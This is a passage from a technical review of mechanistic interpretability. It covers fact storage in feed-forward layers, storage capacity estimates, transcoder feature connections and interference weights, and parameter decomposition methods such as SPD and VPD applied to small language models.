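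Edits also tend to change a fact in some phrasings but not others. Niu and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". The edited model still completed a sentence beginning with "Ottawa" by describing Ottawa as the capital of Canada. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". In larger tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, more than 96% of edits worked on the original prompt, but far fewer worked on reversed statements and synonyms.

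Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The failure on reversed statements could also be explained by the model storing "Canada to Ottawa" and "Ottawa to Canada" separately, so that editing one does not change the other. An inventory would then need an entry for each direction. The failure on synonyms is harder to explain this way, because anyone who knows that dentists treat toothaches knows that they treat tooth pain.

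### Following the lookup through real neurons

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to trace, neuron by neuron, how a model looks up a fact. They studied how Pythia 2.8B identifies whether each of about 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. Each name was two tokens long, so the model had to combine the tokens. The researchers reduced this part of the model to five feed-forward layers, which took the sum of the two tokens' representations as input and gave the right sport 86% of the time.

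The simplest possibility was that single neurons detect names. A neuron that computes ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1) outputs 1 when both tokens are present and 0 when only one is. It could then add all the stored facts about Michael Jordan to the model's computation. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about him. The Google DeepMind team found nine facts about Jordan stored in the model and removed neurons one at a time. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. Removing neurons had moderately similar effects only for the year he entered the professional league and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years.

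Two other tests counted against the idea. Cutting the connections between the five layers made the model worse, so the layers don't each work on the name independently. In the neurons that directly influenced the answer, typically only 23% of the response to the combination of names arose in the neuron itself, so earlier layers had already done most of the combining.

The other hypothesis was that early layers first scramble each name into a nearly unique vector, and later layers then look up the sport. Scrambling would solve a problem with a neuron that adds its inputs from the two tokens and fires when the total passes a threshold. If the neuron fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also fire for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because the two pairs of names have the same combined total.

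The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the activations after each layer, and accuracy rose fairly smoothly through all five. If the early layers only scrambled the names, the sport should not have been readable until the lookup began. Early layers also gave larger outputs for real athletes' names than for made-up combinations, so they already contained some knowledge of which names were real. These findings rule out a strict division into scrambling and lookup, but a looser version is hard to prove or disprove.

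One neuron looked like a readable entry for baseball, though it also responded to unrelated text. It was more active on a baseball player than on another athlete 89.3% of the time, and removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. On Wikipedia text, it also fired on the word "External" in "External links".

Nanda and colleagues say they mostly failed to explain the lookup, and they suspect it may have no readable intermediate steps. A person's name has almost nothing to do with which sport they play, so there is no general rule whose steps could be found. Training only has to find weights that give the right answers, and many such sets of weights may be equally messy. They suggest treating these layers as a large table that turns names into vectors, and studying the vectors instead. Making an inventory of facts this way would mean supplying the names and examining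 activations, rather than reading the weights alone. Their evidence is limited because 1,500 facts are too few to learn much about some 50,000 neurons, and other kinds of facts may have more structure.

A single answer can also draw on more than one lookup. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to favor the correct answer, so removing one need not remove the fact. In November 2025, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear. Their group builds feed-forward layers that store facts they choose, rather than reading facts from trained layers.

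### How many facts can share the same weights

Giving each fact its own neurons is possible but takes many neurons. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a layer with three neurons for every possible pair of a subject and an answer, so 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers require 3 million neurons. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, calculate how much smaller a model can be when facts overlap.

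Their simplest memory is a single matrix. Let e_x be the vector for input *x*, and u_f(x) the vector for its answer, all of length 1. The matrix is the sum of one product per fact:

W = Σ u_f(x) e_xᵀ

Multiplying W by e_x returns the right answer, u_f(x), plus a leftover from every other fact. If the input vectors are all at right angles, the leftovers are zero, but a space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* such vectors. Random vectors overlap slightly, typically by about 1/√d. Each leftover changes the score of a typical wrong answer by the product of two such overlaps, or about 1/d. With N facts and random signs, these changes add up to about √N/d.

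For *d* = 1,000 and 10,000 facts, the interference is 0.1, compared with a score of 1 for the right answer. It reaches 1 only at around a million facts, which is *d*². Nichani and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, a matrix can store about *d*² facts if no two inputs have the same answer, so its capacity is roughly proportional to its number of weights. A feed-forward layer with *m* neurons can store about *m* × *d*. The memories they trained followed both predictions. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) finds the same optimal scaling in a trained one-layer transformer, as long as the input sequences are short.

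Even with overlap, anyone who knows the vectors can read such a memory by computing u_yᵀWe_x for each pair of an input and an answer. The result is near 1 for stored pairs and usually near 0 for the rest, and Wang and Sato read associations out of weight matrices in this way. In the middle of a language model, however, attention and earlier layers assemble the input vector for "Michael Jordan" from two tokens, and researchers generally get that vector by running the model on the name. W alone is therefore not enough to read the facts, because it doesn't contain the list of input vectors, or keys.

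A fact may not be in a feed-forward layer at all. Nichani and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can store its facts in either the attention weights or the feed-forward weights. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) tests where the facts are by replacing the trained feed-forward layer with one that stores different facts. With some changes to the architecture, the transformer's answers matched the facts in the new layer more than 99% of the time. But according to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), transformers of the same size store about two to eight times as many facts when they only have to answer correctly as when they must also pass this replacement test. The likely reason is that, without the test requirement, the attention weights store some of the facts, which an inventory of the feed-forward layers would omit.

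### Measured capacity

Capacity measurements give an idea of how long a complete inventory could be. The unit is the bit, and picking one of 1,024 equally likely answers takes 10 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), trained models on controlled data sets of facts in the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). The models stored at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even after the researchers rounded each weight to 8 bits, and could use that knowledge in later tasks. A model with 8 billion parameters could therefore hold

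8 billion × 2 bits = 16 billion bits = 2 billion bytes

which is 2 gigabytes. The weights themselves take up 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would be 3.6 gigabytes for the same model. They trained GPT-style models of different sizes on random data, which has no patterns to generalise from, and measured how much of it the models memorised. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes this figure as a refinement of the earlier one and uses both to link a closed model's size to how many facts it knows. But the two figures measure different things, because a model can memorise a random sequence without being able to use any part of it to answer a question.

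The figure also depends on the set-up. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a similar test with random labels gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter for a family of small transformers. That number is based on the most the models stored in any of the runs, so it isn't a strict upper limit.

Even by the 2-bit estimate, a model at full capacity would have far too few neurons for each fact to have its own. If a fact means picking one answer out of a million, it takes about 20 bits, so 16 billion bits could hold 800 million facts. Llama 3.1 8B has about 460,000 feed-forward neurons, so a model of that design at full capacity would hold about 1,700 facts per neuron. Real models may hold far fewer, because a fact must appear many times in training to be stored. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1,000 billion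 parameters and 100 passes through the data.

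## Connections between learned features

A network's knowledge also depends on how its parts feed into one another. A neuron with value *v* and activation *s* contributes s × (v·k) to the input of a later neuron with key *k*. The factor v·k depends only on the weights, but it explains little because each neuron may mix several concepts. Such products would be more useful if both units had clear meanings. Transcoders, the sparse replacements for feed-forward layers, are meant to supply such units.

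### A fixed number for each pair of features

Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. They correspond to a neuron's key and value. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show that feature *i* contributes

a_i × (dec_i · enc_j)

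to the input of a later feature *j* at the same token. The activation a_i depends on the text. The dot product, or connection, is the same for every text.

Suppose feature *j* has the encoder vector (1, 1, 0), a feature for Polish surnames has the decoder vector (2, 1, 0), and a feature for English surnames has the decoder vector (1, 2, 0). Both features' connections to *j* are 3. On the name "Kowalski", the Polish feature might have an activation of 4 and contribute 12 to *j*, while the English feature is off and contributes nothing. Someone who studied only this text would conclude that *j* depends on Polish surnames. The connections show that English surnames would activate it too.

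Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature like this in GPT-2 small. Two of its strongest connections came from first-layer features for Eastern European and English surnames. The researchers labelled such first-layer features by multiplying each one's encoder vector by the embedding matrix and looking at the top tokens. For one of them, these were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

Connections between SAE features across a feed-forward layer vary with the input because they pass through the layer's non-linear neurons. A transcoder replaces the layer, and its output is added to the residual stream, which later transcoders take as input. Ignoring normalisation, the direct connections between transcoder features are therefore fixed. Features also influence later tokens through attention heads. The strength of that influence depends on the attention pattern, which the method takes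 from a run of the model and doesn't explain.

To test the approach, the researchers picked random features in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and tried to work out what they respond to without seeing any text. They traced one feature back to semicolons, years, an opening bracket and surnames. They guessed that it fires on semicolons in citations, and the passages that activated it most did include "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". But to find out which earlier features mattered, they had run the model on passages whose words they kept hidden, and they then used the weights to label those features. They carried out only a few such studies and say that a more systematic analysis would strengthen the results.

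### Inheriting descriptions from earlier features

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, automated this kind of reading. Their method, WeightLens, describes the features of a transcoder layer by layer, from the first to the last:

1. It multiplies the encoder vector by the embedding matrix and the decoder vector by the unembedding matrix. It keeps the tokens whose scores are outliers, at least 4 standard deviations from the mean in GPT-2 small and 4.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.
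2. It computes the feature's connections to all features in earlier layers, keeps those beyond 3 standard deviations, and adds the tokens in their descriptions to the list of candidates.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token and drops those that don't activate the feature. The rest, with forms of the same word merged, become the description. Tokens that the feature promotes are an optional addition.

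The second step can succeed where direct projection fails. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma activates on variants of "all", but the top tokens for its encoder vector are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates the feature. It has a very strong connection to a feature in layer 18 whose top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL", and the layer 20 feature inherits these tokens.

WeightLens needs no text collection and no language model to write descriptions, but it isn't strictly data-free because its third step runs the network. That step is hard to omit because strong connections can arise by chance. Gemma's transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer, so if a feature's connections were random numbers from a normal distribution, about 22 from each earlier layer would exceed 3 standard deviations. One feature in layer 21 activates on insects that live on plants, but one of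 its strongest connections is to a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Checking the tokens removed that connection.

The check can also remove correct entries. For example, one feature in layer 3 activates on Python code that draws plots, and it has a strong connection to a feature for "plots" and "plotted". Neither word activates the layer 3 feature on its own, so the check removes both. The word "receptor" does activate it, and often appears in passages that activate it strongly, so the description is correct but incomplete.

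The researchers compared WeightLens with two sets of descriptions that language models wrote from activating passages, one from the website Neuronpedia and one from a method called MaxAct*. The table gives averages over ten layers of Gemma, with about 250 features per layer. All scores are between 0 and 1.

| What the score measures | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity: whether texts written from the description activate the feature | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
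| Responsiveness: whether the feature is more active on natural texts that fit the description | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity: whether it is active only on texts that fit | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness: whether changing the feature changes how often the concept appears in the output | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

WeightLens has a built-in advantage on clarity because its descriptions consist of tokens that have already activated the feature in the third step. Its purity is lower, meaning that the feature is also active on inputs the description leaves out. The purity gap is widest in layer 10, where WeightLens scores 0.29 and the other two methods about 0.55. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the near-zero faithfulness of all three methods to redundancy, since changing a single transcoder feature rarely has a large effect on the output.

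WeightLens produced a checked description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. In Gemma and Llama, most of the described features were in the early layers, with the fewest in the middle layers and somewhat more in the later ones. One group of features in the late layers links a word to its usual continuation, as in "apologize for". The features without a description mostly depend on context, so no single token activates them reliably. Descriptions based on activations are also poor for these features.

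Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, obtained a similar share for SAE features without running the model to find them. They counted a feature as readable if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and a few tokens dominated its scores. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed, though the share depends on the chosen cut-offs. They then switched off 100 readable features per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and compared each with an unreadable feature of matched size. In 88–100% of pairs, switching off the readable feature changed the associated token's score more.

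They also measured how much each feature's decoder vector affects the queries and keys of the next attention layer, and found that this effect peaks in the middle layers. Some features that correspond to no token may therefore direct attention, in which case no list of words would describe them.

### Connections that do nothing useful

Many strong connections between features are meaningless, partly because there are so many pairs that some will have a high cosine similarity by chance. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the cosine between two random directions typically has a size of 1/√2,304, or about 0.02. Two layers with 16,384 features each have 268 million pairs of features between them. Even if all the directions were random, about 8,500 of these pairs would have a cosine above 0.083, four times the typical size. Across all 325 pairs of layers in the model, the total would be about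 2.8 million. Cosine similarity alone can't distinguish these chance matches from real connections of the same size.

Trained directions aren't random, but superposition forces them to overlap as well. In the toy network with five features evenly spaced in two dimensions, each feature only has to reproduce itself, so the network needs just five connections of 1. The other 20 entries in the full table of 25 are 0.31 or −0.81 only because the directions share a plane. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such entries interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They think these weights may be a "fundamental bottleneck" for describing a whole model's circuits, though they present their note as preliminary.

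A simple size threshold can't always separate interference weights from real ones. Their sizes overlap in a harder toy model, which represents 128 features in 16 dimensions and computes a more complicated function. In the simpler models, training a second copy from a different random seed helps to tell them apart, because the real connections are similar in both copies and the interference mostly isn't. Olah and colleagues also offer two stricter definitions of interference. One compares each connection with the value it would ideally have without superposition, and the other is based on whether removing the connection makes the model's predictions worse. Both take too much computation to apply to every connection in a large model, since the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features.

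Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied the removal test to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Rewriting the model as connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores gave about 331 million numbers. The token "IN" has its strongest direct connection to "utions", which never follows it in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse, but other paths nearly always outweigh it. The connection is the embedding of "IN" multiplied by the unembedding vector of "utions", so the false entry doesn't come from a badly learned feature. A strictly data-free reading of the model would include this entry.

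Some large connections are informative and others are misleading, and their size gives little indication of which. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the strongest connections lead to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters, and they improve predictions. But a feature for French word endings has its largest connections to Arabic script, and these are ineffective or harmful.

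Two real connections can also cancel each other out. One feature in this model activates on line breaks in code, and its largest positive inputs seem to come from the position in the text. But position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions sum to a roughly constant number. The most important direct connections are strongly negative ones from other kinds of white space, which stop the feature from activating there. Someone who read only the largest positive entries would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

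Turner and colleagues ranked connections by how much each one changes the output probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens. For "IN", "utions" falls far down the list, while plausible endings such as "T" and "E" rise to the top. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the model's loss by only 0.01, from roughly 3.3. The researchers estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit to the model's predictions would still take 2.4% of the connections, or about 8 million, which is more than the number of weights in the original model.

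### Averaging over a dataset

Anthropic's researchers ran into interference in 2025, when they traced circuits in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers. Many of the fixed connections joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Their main method therefore explains one prompt at a time, using only the features active on it. For a picture of the whole model, they proposed multiplying each connection by a statistic from a large collection of text:

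adjusted connection = (dec_i · enc_j) × average(a_i × a_j) / average(a_j)

Here dec_i is the sum of everything feature *i* writes to the stream before *j* reads it. The added factor is the average activation of *i*, with more weight on tokens where *j* is strongly active. This factor can reverse the order of two connections. For example, a connection of 0.5 with a factor of 2 has an adjusted value of 1, while a connection of 3 between two features that are never active together has an adjusted value of 0.

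The adjustment made more of the strongest connections interpretable, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that the adjusted connections often differ greatly from the original ones and depend on the dataset. The adjustment also can't distinguish interference from knowledge that isn't needed for the text in the dataset. If no text in the dataset mentions Quito, the connection from a Quito feature to an Ecuador feature gets a value of zero, just as the connection from "IN" to "utions" would.

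Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tested how much two factors contribute: the fixed connections between concepts and how often the concepts are active together. They trained cross-layer transcoders on three image models and ranked the concepts that feed into each of 50 classes by each factor separately and by the product of the two. Then they held the top ten concepts at their average activations and measured how often the model still classified images correctly.

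| Concepts held at their average | CLIP | DINO | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten random concepts | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by fixed connection | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by joint activity | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by the product | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The product finds the most important concepts in all three models, so the fixed connections contain information that activity statistics lack. Chen and colleagues call the resulting map input-invariant, meaning that it stays the same for every image, but they needed a large set of images to compute it.

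### Features that come from activations

Even the unadjusted connections depend on data, because training a transcoder requires the activations of the model it imitates. Transcoders for language models are trained on up to billions of tokens, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Turner and colleagues used about 1.64 billion activation samples for their tiny transformer, roughly 17 times the number of tokens they had trained it on.

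A transcoder can also match a layer's outputs without computing them in the same way. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this concern to Chris Olah and adds that an explanation based on such a transcoder may fail on unfamiliar data. One proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the layer's output and how that output changes when the input changes slightly.

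Comparing learned features with the original weights can provide some reassurance. In a case study on the word "red", *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports two transcoder features whose decoder vectors are close to combinations of four neurons' output weights. The features appear to separate out a meaning that several polysemantic neurons share. But this comparison starts from a feature that the transcoder has already learned.

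A transcoder trained on text that never mentions Quito can reproduce the layer's output on that text perfectly without any feature that links Quito to Ecuador. The link remains in the model's weights, but the transcoder has no encoder or decoder vector for it, so no calculation on the transcoder's connections can reveal it.

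## Splitting all the parameters into components

Parameter decomposition writes a network's original weights as a sum of parts, instead of training a substitute as a transcoder does for a layer. Everything in the original weights must therefore be either in one of the parts or in the remainder, which is computed by subtracting the parts from the weights.

### Weights as a sum of parts

Written out in a row, all the weights of a network form one very long vector. A parameter component is another vector of the same length, and the components add up to the original. Since infinitely many sets of vectors have the same sum, the method needs further conditions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, ask for four properties:

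1. The components add up to the network's weights.
2. The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
3. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

The second condition assumes that a network uses different parts on different inputs. If every input used the whole network, there would be no separate parts to find. Without the fourth condition, the whole network could count as a single component.

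The third condition is the strictest. Suppose that on some input, one component adds 5 to the score of "France" and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removed them together would count neither as needed. But removing either one alone changes the score by 5, so under the third condition both are needed.

This condition also rules out components that are just a lookup table of the dataset. For each text, someone could invent a set of weights that gives the right output on that text and is useless elsewhere, then add one last component so that they all sum to the network's weights. With only the matching component switched on, the output would be perfect, even though the components had no relation to how the network works. Switching on a few of the others as well would ruin the output, so these components would fail the condition.

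A full component takes up as much memory as the network itself, so the newer methods work on one matrix at a time and split it into smaller pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix that takes the dot product of the input with a vector V and multiplies another vector, U, by the result. If V is (1, 2) and the input is (3, 1), the dot product is 5, so the subcomponent adds 5U to the full matrix's output. In a feed-forward layer's value matrix, V is a pattern of activity across neurons and U is the direction that pattern adds to the residual stream, so one subcomponent can cover a group of neurons or only part of what a single neuron does.

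Singular value decomposition (SVD) produces pieces of the same form, but they must be orthogonal, and there can be no more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Parameter decomposition drops both limits, so it can represent features in superposition. It also selects pieces by their effect on the network's final output, whereas SVD uses only the matrix itself.

### From attributions to random removal

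Braun and colleagues proposed the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Each component was a vector with one entry for every parameter in the network. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output, ran the network with only the top *k* components, and adjusted them to bring the output closer to the original network's.

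In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey described three problems with APD in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Each added component takes as much memory as the whole network. Researchers have to choose *k* in advance, and in toy networks APD found the right mechanisms only for a narrow range of settings. Its gradient estimates are often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed.

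Their own method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), uses rank-one subcomponents and tests removal directly. A small trained function predicts each subcomponent's causal importance, *g*, on each input. This is a number between 0 and 1 for how far the network depends on that subcomponent. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, and one with an importance of 0.5 keeps at least half its strength. Training keeps the output of this partly dismantled network close to the original output, while a penalty pushes all the importances towards zero. A subcomponent should therefore end up with a high importance only if the output suffers without it.

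The toy network that represents five features in two dimensions makes a good test, because its mechanisms are known. Its weight matrix W has one column of two numbers per feature, and the network computes

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Suppose the columns have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart, and *b* subtracts 0.31 from each output. When only feature 1 is on, its output is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69, and the other four outputs are zero. Halving column 2 lowers feature 2's value before the subtraction from 0.31 to 0.155, so its output stays at zero. Any combination of reductions to columns 2 to 5 also leaves the outputs unchanged. But column 1 appears twice in the calculation of feature 1's output, so halving it lowers the value before the subtraction from 1 to 0.25, and the output drops to zero. The network therefore needs only column 1 on this input, which means that the five columns are the true mechanisms.

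Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD on this network with 20 subcomponents. Five ended up with an appreciable size, and each matched one column, with an average cosine of 1.000 and 99% of the original length. The vectors from APD were about 10% too short.

A harder version of the network tests for feature splitting, the tendency of a dictionary to break features into narrower ones as it grows. The middle of this network contains a two-by-two identity matrix, which passes on its input unchanged. A transcoder trained on this step could learn a separate feature for each of the five input directions, or for even finer distinctions. SPD found two subcomponents for the identity matrix, the fewest that can add up to it.

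Using five pieces, one for each direction, would not have worked. For a direction w, the piece wwᵀ passes on that direction at full strength, but the five pieces add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix, which breaks the first condition. Scaling each piece by 0.4 corrects the sum, but then each passes on its own direction at only 0.4 of full strength, and the network needs all five pieces on every input instead of two.

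Another toy network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. APD and SPD both split its input matrix into 100 parts, one per function. For the output matrix, APD also found about 100 parts, while SPD found a single block that the network uses on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues had not known which result to expect, but they now think APD was wrong because of a badly chosen *k*. SPD also splits the output matrix into roughly one part per function if the penalty on importance is too high, although the output then becomes less accurate. When nobody knows the true mechanisms, the number of parts can depend on settings like these.

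### Searching for the worst removal

Random removal proved too weak a test for language models. A decomposition can pass on almost every random combination and still fail badly on a few, and Bushnaq and colleagues found such failures by searching for them. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds an optimiser that searches for the most damaging strengths the importances allow. If a subcomponent is unimportant, no strength the optimiser chooses for it should do harm.

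An unrestricted search would be too harsh. In superposition, every inactive circuit adds a little noise to the output. If 1,000 circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total is typically about 0.3. By removing only the circuits with negative noise, the optimiser could raise the total to about 5 and change the output, even though the network isn't using any of them. The researchers therefore make the optimiser use the same strengths for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition, so it has to find faults that recur across many inputs.

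A second change addresses subcomponents that serve two unrelated functions, often one when V·x is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. SPD's penalty does not favor splitting them, because the two halves would together be used at least as often as the whole. VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than in proportion to frequency of use, so one subcomponent used half the time receives a larger penalty than two used a quarter of the time each.

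VPD also treats the leftover explicitly. For each matrix, it defines a Δ-component,

Δ = W − (U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …)

which makes the sum exact by definition. The Δ-component always has an importance of zero, so training requires the network to work without it, and a further penalty keeps it small.

### A language model in ten thousand pieces

The researchers, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, applied VPD to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter transformer they had trained on part of the Pile. They split six matrices in each layer, 24 in total, but not the embedding matrix, which this model also uses for unembedding. That matrix holds more than half of the parameters, so the decomposition covers about 28 million.

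VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available, and 9,972 of them ended up "alive", meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At a typical token, 205 had an importance above zero. The decomposition helps mainly by reducing how much of the network someone has to consider for one token. The full set of live subcomponents isn't necessarily smaller than the 28 million weights it describes, since writing it out would take between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many of the subcomponents belong to the larger matrices.

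The next table shows how well the model predicts text when different parts of the decomposition are switched on. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

| What is switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important subcomponents, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
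| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The important subcomponents alone therefore perform like a model that received about an eighth of the training. When an SAE with 16 million features replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4, the equivalent figure was 10%, but the two models are too different to draw a firm conclusion.

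Searching for damaging removals gives worse results. The researchers measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst strengths, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160, by which point the output had changed drastically. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because of the noise problem, but they think much more robustness is achievable. They don't know how much is enough, but suggest that a decomposition is good enough if it survives the removals people would realistically make when studying or editing the model.

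### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four feed-forward layers at once and measuring how much the loss rose. For the same number of active units, however these were counted, the loss rose less with VPD than with transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's output. But VPD is trained on the model's final predictions, which gives it an advantage in this test. When the transcoders were trained with the same objective, VPD no longer did better overall.

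Those transcoders had a different weakness, in that each did well only on the kind of residual stream it was trained on. Some were trained on the original model's stream, and others on a stream that already contained the errors of earlier replacements.

| Method | Increase in loss, same conditions as training | Increase in loss, other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
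| Transcoders trained on the altered stream | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The likely explanation is that transcoders trained together learn to compensate for one another's errors, which the original layers never do. VPD's pieces can't do this to the same degree, because they have to add up to the real weights and work in many partial combinations. This is good evidence that the pieces are closer to what the layers compute, but weaker evidence that each piece is a separate mechanism.

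Subcomponents are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. The researchers gave a language model several passages that activated a subcomponent or feature and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, provided the passages came from tokens where the subcomponent's importance was above 0.1.

The methods differed more clearly in feature splitting. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the usual number. (This count uses a stricter definition than the figure of 9,972.) In transcoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

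They also counted how many units in a small decomposition had more than one close match (cosine above 0.5) in a larger one. In a transcoder with about 4,000 features per layer, 57% of features did, compared with only 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. This second comparison is less convincing because VPD's subcomponents often have no close match at all in another run.

Five runs of VPD that differed only in their random starting point produced noticeably different lists of subcomponents. The researchers matched each subcomponent in one run with the most similar one in another. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the write directions, 0.52 for the read directions, and only 0.28 for the rank-one matrices that combine them. Untrained subcomponents scored about 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01, so the runs do have something in common. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81, but those trained on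 the final predictions scored 0.44, slightly worse than VPD.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that a network may have many equally good decompositions rather than one true set of mechanisms. If so, an inventory made with VPD would be one valid way to divide up the model. Researchers would need to know which entries recur from run to run before they could count the model's mechanisms or show that a particular one was missing.

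### Attention, circuits and an edit

Other methods have had difficulty with attention, partly because several heads can share a task. VPD splits the matrices for all heads in a layer together, so one subcomponent can span several heads, and most do.

In the model's second layer, for example, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Together they make the model attend to tokens just before the current one. They do this most strongly in one head, which a head-by-head analysis would single out as the "previous token head", but they also do it in several others. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had paid much attention to them. Removing any other query subcomponent in the layer had no distinguishable effect.

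The researchers found such pairs by multiplying the write vectors of query and key subcomponents, adjusting for the distance between the two tokens. This calculation relies almost entirely on the weights, but it needs data to establish whether each subcomponent's V·x is mostly positive or mostly negative. Without that, it can't show whether a pair increases or reduces attention.

Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is a problem". It pairs with two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and one that responds mainly to "there". The pairing is crude, so a verb late in a passage can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

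To follow a whole computation, the researchers gave the model "The princess lost" and looked for the subcomponents behind its prediction of "her", which had a probability of 0.586. When they switched off all but six subcomponents, the probability rose to 0.895. One path carried the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other detected the verb and made a pronoun more likely.

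But when the optimiser chose the strengths of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A better explanation kept the probability at 0.443 in the same test, but it needed 150 subcomponents, and the researchers didn't try to explain all of them. The six had reproduced the answer but left out whatever suppresses other predictions. The researchers suspect that published circuits are often too small for the same reason, because many studies find circuits by switching off everything else.

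The researchers also edited the model by hand. Six subcomponents in the third layer's value matrix are active almost only on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". In one of them, they replaced the write direction with the unembedding direction for "o", reversing its sign because this subcomponent's V·x is negative on emoticons. The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

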